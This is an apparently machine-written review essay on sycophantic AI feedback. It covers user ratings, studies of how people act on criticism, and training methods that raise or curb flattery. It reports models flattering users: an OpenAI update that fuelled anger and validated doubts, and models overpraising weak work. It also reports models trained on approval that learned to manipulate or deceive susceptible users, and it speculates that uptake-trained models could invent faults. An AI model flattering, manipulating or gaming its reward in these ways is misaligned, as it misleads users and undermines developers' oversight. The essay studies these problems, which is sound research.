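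Users can be less satisfied with an AI that puts accuracy first, and trust it less. Naveed and Fain had participants discuss policies such as a four-day working week with an AI and then rate it on a five-point scale. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly pressed each version to give up a correct answer. At the end, the objective version was still right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6% and the most sycophantic one on 8.7%. Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between accuracy and user ratings the accuracy–approval gap. Their participants never saw the accuracy test, though, so they didn't knowingly prefer the less reliable AI.

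Making the AI more sycophantic than usual didn't improve people's ratings of it. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But people may prefer a sycophantic AI to one that withholds approval. In another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

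### Why the results differ

The table leaves out Maier and colleagues, who compared AI with human advice and didn't vary how agreeable the AI was.

| Study | Task | Less agreeable AI, compared with | What people decided or did | What they thought of the less agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disputes | Disapproving, compared with endorsing | More willing to make amends | Lower quality, less trust |
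| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal advice over three weeks | Neutral or challenging, compared with sycophantic | Weaker intentions to follow the advice | Less helpful, less understanding |
| Bo and colleagues | Repairing programs | Correcting, compared with confirming | Much better programs | Equally helpful and enjoyable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 short decisions | Ordinary, compared with more sycophantic | Moved further from their first leaning | More useful and enjoyable |
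| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary, compared with always agreeing | Used and followed it more | More trust |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Presenting both sides, compared with agreeing | No significant change of attitude overall | More authentic with compliments, less without |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions | Objective, compared with ordinary | Changed opinions about as often | Less respect, satisfaction and trust |

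Studies disagree about what people like largely because they define "less sycophantic" differently. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments it means disapproving, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's it means an ordinary chatbot, and ordinary chatbots already agree with users a great deal. Naveed and Fain's ordinary chatbot took the user's side on 71.7% of questions in one standard test, where an even-handed chatbot would do so on about 50%. Users seem fairly content with that level of agreement, since they gain little from more of it and often resent a chatbot that agrees much less.

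How much people's views change also depends on which models are compared. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on political issues such as gun control and abortion. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models did not change attitudes in those experiments, but models instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

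Tasks differ in whether users can find out that the AI was wrong. Half of Carro's participants saw the correct answers, and many people lost patience with an AI that only repeated what they said. Users who ask about a quarrel seldom see a correct answer, so they can go on trusting an AI that sides with them. Feedback on a cover letter is probably more like advice about a quarrel. The applicant may hear that she didn't get an interview, but she is unlikely to hear that it was because her letter didn't mention the museum.

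AI feedback may also have less effect on people who already know more about the matter. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI's verdict moved people's sense of being right by 1.5 to 2 points when they imagined a stranger's dispute, but by only 1 point when they discussed their own in a live chat. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people presumably have firmer opinions about their own behaviour. Writers know their own drafts well, so an honest verdict may move them less than it moved people judging a stranger.

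Finally, the studies measured different outcomes, and an AI can affect one without affecting another. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, though this difference became uncertain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. A study that recorded only opinions would have missed these drops in confidence. Doubt about a draft is useful if it leads the writer to revise, but not if she only feels worse and sends the draft unchanged.

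## How often people avoid, ignore or use feedback in practice

Unlike most participants in experiments, the museum applicant can stop using the assistant after one honest reply. Flattery may therefore have less effect on her current letter than on whether she asks for feedback on the next one. People say they are more inclined to return to agreeable chatbots, but whether they actually return is better evidence.

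### Leaving a critic behind

Employees may avoid colleagues who rate them lower than they rate themselves. Green, Gino and Staats (2016), in *Shopping for Confirmation*, followed about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. Each December the employees rated themselves and one another, and each January they named the colleagues in their network. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from the next list if that colleague's review had been less favourable than their self-rating. When their job required them to keep the contact, they looked for new contacts outside their usual group. Those who did so performed worse over the following year.

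The company's data can't show that the reviews caused the breaks, because two people who fall out may rate each other badly and also stop working together. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 305 students, who each wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that rated the story two points above or below the student's own rating. After the higher rating, 70.1% wanted to work with the same partner on a trivia task, compared with 56.2% after the lower one. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 14-point gap is about 3 to 25 points.

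In a further experiment, the gap also appeared when the favourable review matched the student's own rating. A partner could therefore keep a student without flattery by rating the story at least as highly as the student did. An honest assistant can do that for users who judge their work accurately, but not for those who overrate it. Students who first had a chance to affirm themselves did not find the low rating threatening and kept the partner, as self-affirmation theory predicts.

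How much harm a lower return rate does depends on what each visit achieves. If the same share r of users return after every visit, the average user makes 1 / (1 − r) visits, so:

total corrections = corrections per visit / (1 − r)

Suppose users returned to an assistant as often as the students chose their partner again. Suppose also that on each visit they corrected the same share of nine faults as in the café owner's loan application, which was 10% with the flattering assistant and 40% with the honest one.

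| | Flattering assistant | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share who return after each visit | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| Average number of visits | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Corrections per visit | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Total corrections | 3.0 | 8.2 |

On these figures, the honest assistant would lead to more corrections even if nobody returned to it, because a single visit would produce 3.6. The flattering assistant would match it only if about 89% of its users returned each time. The correction counts are invented and the return rates come from a single choice about a human partner, but the calculation shows how much flattery would have to increase return visits to be justified.

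### Not looking, and not taking it in

People who stay in contact with a critic can still avoid the criticism by not reading it. Mensink and King (2020) used a university's computer records to see whether students opened their feedback files. Students left 42% of the files unopened when they could see their mark elsewhere, but only 17% when the mark was inside the file. Some students probably left files unopened out of indifference or lack of time rather than fear, and those with good marks may have seen no reason to read the feedback.

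An experiment by Eil and Rao (2011) better distinguishes fear of feedback from indifference to it. The researchers ranked students within groups of ten on an IQ test and on looks, then told each student several times whether they ranked above or below another member of the group. After good news, students adjusted their beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule, but after bad news they took less account of how strong the evidence was. The researchers then offered to reveal the exact ranks. Students who expected a low rank tended to want to be paid to learn it, which indifference can't explain.

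Even people who hear that they were wrong may learn little from it. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) ran five experiments in which 1,674 people answered questions with two possible answers. Being told "wrong" therefore revealed the right answer as clearly as being told "right", yet people who had heard "wrong" did worse on a later test. They learned as much from other people's failures as from their successes, which suggests that they stopped paying attention when their own failures threatened their self-esteem. The applicant has an advantage over these participants because the assistant's comments stay on her screen while she revises, so she doesn't have to remember them.

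However, people want criticism more than others expect. In a pilot study by Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022), researchers conducted a survey with a visible mark on their faces, such as lipstick or chocolate, and only 4 of 155 people told them about it. In five experiments with 1,984 participants, people who could have given constructive feedback underestimated how much the other person wanted it. Finkelstein and Fishbach found that most students chose to hear about their less effective habits. These studies asked people what they wanted, whereas Green and colleagues observed what people did after an unfavourable review. The findings are compatible because someone can sincerely ask for criticism and still avoid the critic afterwards.

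Francesca Gino co-wrote both the work with Abi-Esber and the study of employees who dropped their critics. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. Both results therefore need independent replication before anyone relies heavily on them.

### Pupils who change nothing

AI feedback often has no visible effect. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026) describes a study by Jansen and colleagues of 14,236 pupils who received AI comments on their writing from the German platform FelloFish. Of these pupils, 6,889 (48%) handed in a revision with no changes.

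Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci report in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* that the platform had asked these pupils to revise. They also report that grade level, type of task and the linguistic features of the feedback made no difference to how many revised. This is weak evidence against tone as the main cause, because comments from a single platform probably vary little in warmth.

Students also ignored automated feedback long before language models. In a 2004 study of Criterion, an essay-marking program in American schools, 71% of students submitted their essay only once, although they could have revised and resubmitted it.

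Bühler and colleagues summarise a study by Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein in which 937 German pupils received automated feedback and instructions to revise. A fifth didn't revise, 47% revised without improving, and about a third improved. Pupils with lower cognitive ability were more likely not to revise (d = 0.48), and pupils who found the task worthwhile in itself were more likely to succeed (d = 0.29). These differences suggest that skill and interest matter, and it isn't obvious that compliments would increase either.

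Pupils also act more often on the easy comments. In a study by Yu and Xie, which *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* also describes, high-school students acted on 86% of AI comments about surface matters such as grammar, but only 32% of those about meaning. If the applicant followed this pattern, they would probably correct a comma and leave out the museum. A platform that reported only the share of suggestions its users accept could raise that share by making more comments about surface matters.

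Bühler and colleagues analysed 23,650 submissions from a year of voluntary use of PEER, a free German website on which a language model comments on pupils' texts. The feedback is encouraging and names strengths before suggesting improvements, but only 15.5% of learners went through more than one round of it.

The true share of pupils who revised is probably higher. The website did not record who its users were, so the researchers treated two submissions as drafts of one text if their wording was similar enough. A pupil who rewrote a story from scratch would look like a new user, and one who revised a story but gave it straight to the teacher would not appear again. Without user records, nobody can tell how many pupils came back with a different text, which is the figure that matters most for the argument about return visits.

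The texts that pupils resubmitted improved slightly in quality (by 0.067 points, r = 0.17), and weaker writers gained most. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain may have come from making a second attempt rather than from the comments. Chance may also explain part of the weaker writers' larger gain, because texts with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time.

### Putting the comments in people's way

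Developers can change how often people act on feedback without changing its wording. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* compares three versions of a university platform where 13,037 students wrote 51,296 quiz questions and other study materials for classmates. Each version ran for one semester.

In one semester, students could click an icon to ask an AI for help. They opened it for 1% of their drafts, and they then edited the draft in 32 of 15,548 cases (0.2%). In another semester, students saw a fixed list of strengths and suggestions, and they edited the draft immediately afterwards in 18.8% of cases. The third version turned the suggestions into items that students could select and discuss with the AI before revising, though they could skip this step. Students then edited the draft in 28.9% of cases.

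The difference between 0.2% and 18.8% is too large to dismiss. Hardly anyone looked for feedback, so few could use it. The increase from 18.8% to 28.9% is less certain because the researchers counted only edits made directly after the comments for the fixed list, but any later edit for the selectable list. The platform also moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and the students were different people. And an edit after a comment may be unrelated to what the comment recommended.

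The work improved very little. Classmates' ratings, adjusted for repeated work by the same student, averaged 4.33 out of 5 with the selectable list and 4.19 with the fixed one. Students who had the icon averaged 4.24, or 0.05 points above the fixed list, even though nearly all of them worked without AI comments. Differences between semesters alone therefore seem able to shift the average by that much, which is more than a third of the selectable list's apparent advantage over the fixed one.

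People who choose to use feedback might have done better than others even without it. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) gave some of 885 trainee tutors the option of AI explanations. They used the trainees' behaviour during the lessons, such as how long they spent and how much they wrote, to predict who would ask for explanations. Trainees who were predicted to be more likely to ask scored higher on the final test. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the explanations helped significantly in two of the seven lessons (d = 0.28 and 0.33). A company that compared its keenest users with everyone else without a similar adjustment would overstate the effect of its feedback.

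### Expert reviewers and preprint authors

The most reliable field estimate of what AI feedback adds comes from a study of ICLR peer reviewers, because it randomly selected which reviews the AI would comment on. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used five cooperating language models to check reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The selected reviewers received private suggestions about an hour after submitting and could ignore them.

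Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The comparison slightly overstates the system's effect by leaving out reviews that were randomly selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, still more than double the control group's rate. Researchers who didn't know which version was which also judged the updated reviews clearer and more informative.

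Thakkar and colleagues counted 12,222 suggestions that reviewers had worked into their reviews, or about 2.4 for each updated review. A typical message contained three or four suggestions. Reviewers who revised therefore seem to have used most of what they got, but almost three-quarters didn't revise. If flattery helps here, it would have to do so by getting more reviewers to start revising.

These messages contained no flattery. One that Chen and colleagues reproduce begins with thanks to the reviewer for contributing to the conference, followed by questions about why the reviewer thinks the paper doesn't belong there and which earlier studies the authors should discuss. It is polite but contains hardly any praise. The trial had no flattering version, so it can't show whether praise would have raised the 26.6%, but it shows that thousands of experts will act on AI comments about their own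 writing without flattery.

In Chen and colleagues' survey, the share of reviewers who said they had revised was about twice the share in the conference's records. Reviewers who had revised may have been more willing to answer the survey, and some respondents may have misremembered. Those who hadn't revised mostly complained that the suggestions were redundant or concerned only the wording, and one suspected laziness. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). This fits poorly with the theory that experts respond more to criticism, though experienced reviewers may have had less to fix.

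Unrequested feedback has much less effect when it arrives after people have moved on to other work. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. For about half of the preprints, the researchers received an email linking to AI comments on their paper one to five months after they posted it. Over the next month, they posted 4.4 new versions per 100 papers, compared with 3.9 in the control group.

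That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one extra version for every 200 papers. The figures include authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments could be larger. The control group received no email, so some authors in the other group may have revised simply because the email reminded them of their paper. The increase was statistically significant among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, but not among more established authors or those in English-speaking countries. The first two groups may find it harder to get comments from colleagues.

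Wang and colleagues also looked at authors' use of AI over the following year. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, AI wrote an estimated 15.0% of the text in later abstracts by those who had received the comments and 14.2% by those who hadn't. One unsolicited critique evidently didn't put researchers off AI, although using it to write an abstract is different from asking it for more criticism.

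| Setting | What researchers counted | With AI feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FelloFish (Jansen and colleagues) | Pupils who changed their text | 52% | None |
| PEER (Bühler and colleagues) | Learners with more than one round of feedback | 15.5% | None |
| University platform (*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*) | Drafts that students edited afterwards | 28.9% with selectable suggestions | 18.8% with a fixed list, 0.2% with an optional icon |
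| ICLR (Thakkar and colleagues) | Reviews that reviewers updated | 26.6% | 9.4% without feedback |
| Preprints (Wang and colleagues) | New versions per 100 papers in a month | 4.4 | 3.9 without feedback |

The records show that inaction is common and that the timing and placement of comments can matter a great deal. The percentages in different rows measure different things, so they don't show that pupils are more receptive than professors. Pupils using FelloFish were asked to revise, while the preprint authors had already published their work online.

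None of these systems randomly varied how much it flattered people. To learn about flattery from records like these, a developer would have to vary the praise at random, follow users for months and count those who left. If the most easily discouraged users had left, an average over only those who remained would make harsh feedback look better than it is.

### Criticism of every reply

Some people find constant AI criticism discouraging. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 94 novice counsellors practised by text with patients simulated by a language model. About half also received AI feedback on each reply. The feedback could praise a strength or explain a weakness, and it suggested a different reply for each weakness.

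One novice received suggestions for improvement on six of seven replies and told the researchers, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI." Another was upset because the AI kept repeating the same point. Several others rejected comments as contradictory or too focused on feelings, which are complaints about accuracy more than harshness.

Yet novices did better with feedback than with practice alone. The share of replies that showed strong empathy rose by 5.4 percentage points among novices who also got feedback and fell by 9.6 points among those who only practised. The difference between the groups was fairly large (d = 0.72), although the rise on its own was not statistically significant. The language model that scored the replies was trained on the same expert comments as the model that gave the feedback, so the scores may partly reflect how well novices picked up the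 view of empathy in those comments.

The discouraged novices were probably a minority. Louie and colleagues analysed interviews with 16 people from the feedback group, half of them chosen because they had rated the feedback as moderately helpful or worse. Of all 94 participants, 84% said they were comfortable with AI feedback. Changes in the novices' confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so the criticism didn't clearly undermine it.

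However, the novices were paid for a single 75-minute session, and an experimenter reminded them to read the feedback. A novice who felt that nothing would ever be right had no later session to skip. The researchers worry that repeated corrections could eventually lead trainees to give up counselling. They suggest that the AI may criticise more than a human supervisor would, and that it could group similar mistakes and show one example of each. Criticising less or grouping mistakes would reduce the amount of criticism without adding compliments. The novice who received six suggestions objected to their number, which flattery would not have reduced.

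### Whether criticism hurts less from a machine

If people mainly fear a critic's judgement, they may need less protection from an AI's criticism than from a colleague's, because an AI will not think less of them or tell others about their work. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* cites research by Gero and colleagues in which writers could turn to AI for help with work that still felt too personal to show anyone. It recommends that pupils first revise privately with AI comments and only then discuss their texts with classmates.

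This suggests that people will seek AI feedback more readily, but it doesn't show that the criticism hurts less once they read it. The counsellors' comfort with AI feedback doesn't show that either, because the study didn't compare it with feedback from a human supervisor. In the older experiments on motivation, written or recorded criticism was more discouraging than criticism in person, which suggests that AI criticism might hurt more.

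The number of comments people accept doesn't show how threatening they find the critic. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing who had written them. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. Because the students didn't know the source, the difference must come from the comments themselves. The AI's may have been less accurate or relevant.

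Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 354 economics students to receive either ordinary comments from teaching assistants or comments written with suggestions from an AI, which the assistants could accept, edit or discard. Students who received the AI-assisted comments revised their essays better (d = 0.50), and the benefit grew as assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive criticism, though later test scores didn't differ between the groups. Students used the extra criticism even though a person was judging them, as in the other group. No group received comments from the AI alone, so we can't tell from this trial whether students would have used even more of the criticism if it had come from a machine.

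In the closest thing to a direct test, Cheng and colleagues found that a verdict on a quarrel influenced people about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a human. However, someone can accept a verdict and still feel hurt by it.

A proper test would give people identical praise or identical criticism, label each as human or AI at random, and see who comes back:

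extra loss from a human critic = (return after human praise − return after human criticism) − (return after AI praise − return after AI criticism)

Suppose that criticism from a person reduced the share who return from 70% to 56%, roughly as it did among the story writers, and that criticism from an AI reduced it only to 63%. The drop would be 7 percentage points larger after criticism from a person. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 1,440 people in each of its four groups, or more than 5,700 in total. None of the studies described here that compare human and AI feedback is nearly that large.

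Even if AI criticism hurts less, people may abandon an AI more easily than a person. An employee who avoids a critical colleague still sees that colleague at work, and some employees at the food-processing company had to keep working with their critics. The applicant can switch from an honest assistant to a more flattering one in a few seconds, without having to explain why to anyone.

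## What models should be trained to do

Because users can switch assistants in a few seconds, developers have a commercial reason to train their models on what users like. They could instead penalise excess praise, reward advice that people carry out, wait to see how people's work turns out and train on the results, or train the model to agree less. A model could do well on any of these measures and still give bad feedback.

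### Ratings from users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ratings helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. The company fine-tunes a model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

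The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

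The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor check, since people often like sycophantic replies.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. Developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. In the most common version, the gap between two rewards depends on how many people prefer each response:

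reward gap = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model gives each response:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that before training, a model calls weak cover letters ready 20% of the time and corrects them the rest of the time, and that all the flattering replies get one reward and all the corrections another. The table shows how often the model flatters after training.

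| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

If raters prefer flattery to corrections by 55 to 45, strong training more than triples the rate of flattery. If they slightly prefer corrections, the same training nearly eliminates it. Real rewards vary among flattering replies and among corrections, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can increase flattery even if the average flattering reply scores lower than the average correction. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

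They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest change to training that keeps sycophancy from rising. In the 60% row, the penalty would equal the reward gap, about 0.41, and the model would still flatter 20% of the time. The penalty keeps training from making flattery worse but doesn't remove the flattery already there. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, which is harder for "my letter is finished" than for a sum.

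### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as less effusively agreeable than its predecessor. Users complained that it felt cold, and within weeks OpenAI had brought back older models and made GPT-5 friendlier. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as promising "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". OpenAI also said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

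Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The difference depends on when the model gives the praise. "Great start" is warranted if the model reserves it for drafts that start well. If the model says it about every draft, it is flattery, even if it's small and friendly, and users learn nothing from it.

OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. In November 2025 it made GPT-5.1 warmer by default and added style settings such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and protested when it changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a more conversational default in January 2026 and a "more measured and grounded" tone in February, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In March the company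 cut back on caveats, and then on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), a new default model used fewer gratuitous emoji and more of the information it had about each user.

These complaints are evidence of what people enjoy, but only weak evidence of whether they act on feedback. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than flattery, and people who complain about a change may not be typical users. OpenAI hasn't published figures on whether users revised their work less with GPT-5. It also described the complaint as being about formality, and a developer can make replies less formal without telling users that a weak letter is ready.

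### Penalising excess praise

A developer could aim at flattery directly by measuring how much praise a reply contains and subtracting what the work deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues published a measure of this kind in June 2026. They first calculate how much praise is warranted:

W = α·σ(β0 + βΔ(V − E))

V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality one would expect from this person, both from 0 to 1. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises as people exceed expectations but never goes above α. The two β terms set the starting level and how steeply it rises, and have nothing to do with the β in reinforcement learning. If P is the praise in the reply, then:

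excess = max(0, P − W)

Vennemeyer and colleagues do this separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and add the results with different weights. A language model produces P by rating the strength of the praise in each sentence. "That's correct" gets a low rating and "an exceptionally insightful observation" a high one.

This example uses invented values of α = 1, β0 = 0 and βΔ = 4. The museum applicant's letter has a quality of V = 0.4, and one would expect E = 0.6 from a graduate. V − E is −0.2, so W is σ(−0.8), or about 0.31. A gushing reply with P = 0.9 therefore contains 0.59 too much praise. The table also includes a strong letter from the same applicant and replies with less praise.

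| Letter | Praise given (P) | Praise warranted (W) | Excess | Earned praise withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (V = 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Weak (V = 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weak (V = 0.4) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Strong (V = 0.9) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

Only the first reply has any excess, so the measure on its own would not penalise a model for withholding praise that the applicant deserves for the open day. Penalising the distance between P and W in both directions would correct this. But a model could still drop "superb", keep the false verdict "It's ready to send" and receive almost no penalty, because that verdict contains so little praise.

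The researchers applied their measure to 13,200 test cases in which people of varying ability submitted work of varying quality. Some models gave excessive praise much more often than others.

| Model | All replies | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | Not given in the text |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

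GPT-5.4's overall rate of excessive praise is uncertain. The paper reports 15.2% for the half of cases that ended with "What do you think?" and 7.1% for the half that did not, which average about 11%. The question made excessive praise more common in all four models. This matters for feedback because people who want comments on a draft usually ask for them.

Models also adjusted their praise very little to the quality of the work. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise the work warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise for GPT-5.4's users rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. It overpraised weak work and, on this scale, underpraised the best. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers fitted the scale by ranking replies, but the narrow range of the model's praise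 doesn't depend on that. Developers should therefore want praise to vary more with the quality of the work, as well as to fall on average.

Most of the excessive praise was for insight, such as calling an ordinary argument nuanced. Praise for completing a task was excessive in only 4 to 5% of replies. Deleting all praise would remove many accurate statements along with the inflated ones.

People disagree about which replies are excessive. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged the same replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judged against the teachers' ratings, the measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 when it was simply asked to judge. A developer who used a general-purpose model as the judge in training would often reward the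 wrong replies.

The term E needs the most care of any in the formula. If the applicant were a school-leaver with an expected quality of 0.3, the same weak letter would warrant praise of 0.60 instead of 0.31. That is reasonable if the expectation comes from her experience, but a model may also form expectations from her race or sex. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of AI feedback on school essays, found that language models gave more praise and less criticism to the same essay when the prompt described the writer as Black. Such feedback leaves some pupils with fewer corrections, and they may take the easy praise as a sign of low expectations. Developers should estimate E from earlier work or a stated level of experience, and check that the number of corrections doesn't change with the writer's background.

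It is also unknown which level of praise leads to the most revision. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured whether praise matched the work, but acknowledge that they did not test how the praise affected users.

### Rewarding uptake

If the aim is for people to act on feedback, it seems natural to reward the model when they do. An assistant built into a word processor could record which suggestions the writer follows and use the share of suggestions followed as its reward.

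A model can most easily raise the share of its comments that users act on by giving easy advice. Yu and Xie found that high-school students acted on 86% of surface comments and 32% of comments about meaning. At those rates, a comment about a comma would earn a model 2.7 times as much reward as one about the missing museum, and training would steadily replace comments about meaning with surface comments. Agreement would earn even more reward, because people can follow it without changing anything.

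A developer could give more weight to important changes. If adding a missing paragraph about the museum counted ten times as much as fixing a comma, the comment about the paragraph would earn a reward of 3.2 and the comment about the comma 0.86. But the model could then earn more by pressuring people to comply. For instance, it could exaggerate ("No museum will read past your first line") or invent serious faults. The applicant would revise more, and the developer would see excellent results in its records even though the feedback was misleading.

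Training models to maximize uptake could teach them to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and some models learned to win approval through manipulation or deception. When only about 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models could learn to identify them and treat everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. The study used simulated users and rewarded approval rather than uptake, but approval and uptake are both reactions that a model can influence. Researchers had already described the more general risk that a model trained hard enough on a stand-in for the real goal can end up doing worse on the goal itself.

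How often users act on feedback is more useful for testing a model than for training it. A developer can compare how many serious faults users correct after getting feedback from each of two versions of an assistant, without training either version to maximise that number.

### Rewarding later results

Users who rate advice later have had time to find out whether it was good. An applicant who loved a flattering reply may rate it lower after three rejections. For a similar reason, OpenAI said in its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

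Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a faster version in *RLHS*. They had a language model simulate what would happen after a conversation, such as a buyer discovering that a product lacks the feature she wanted, and collected ratings only after the simulation. In their tests with people, models trained this way helped users reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings.

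Hindsight works best when the consequence is plain and the advice caused it. A buyer can see that the feature is missing, but a job applicant sees only that she got no interview, possibly because 200 other people applied. If honest feedback raised the chance of an interview from 10% to 15%, a large improvement, an experiment would need about 680 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, the developer would learn only which of two assistants is better. Training requires judging thousands of individual replies, and the result of any one application is mostly luck.

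A simulated employer could evaluate every letter within seconds, but the simulation would have to be realistic. If the model playing the employer also rates polished, empty letters highly, training will produce more of them.

The quality of the next draft is a better compromise. Judges who don't know which feedback the applicant received can grade it soon after she revises, and it depends much less on luck than an interview does. But the quickest way for a model to improve the draft is to write it for her. That may suit an applicant who wants one good letter, but it would defeat the purpose of feedback for a pupil. In several trials, the benefit of AI comments mostly disappeared once students worked without them. A developer who cares about learning would also have to grade something the person later writes alone.

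### Training against agreement

Researchers have tried to make models less agreeable without waiting for results. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the idea that models side with users partly because they don't account for everyone else. Its method, PlurPO, applies to descriptions of personal conflicts.

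A model first lists the other people a situation affects. For example, if a researcher asks whether it's all right to let an AI write her conference reviews, the list includes the people whose papers she is reviewing. The model then writes ten varied replies, some from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model plays each person, including the user, and vetoes any reply containing an endorsement or criticism that person couldn't accept. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that nobody vetoed. The method needs no human ratings or correct answers.

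Across four models, PlurPO reduced endorsement of statements about harmful intentions from 34.4% to 3.4%. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, models sided with the poster 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. On ordinary requests for advice, the target was to approve as often as people do, and the average gap from that target shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

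The researchers also tested whether the trained model was too critical. It more often blamed Reddit users whom the forum had cleared, although its verdicts were better overall than those of the other methods. In another test, the model was given both sides of the same quarrel. It excused both people in 26.6% of cases, down from 62.9%, and blamed both about as often as it excused both.

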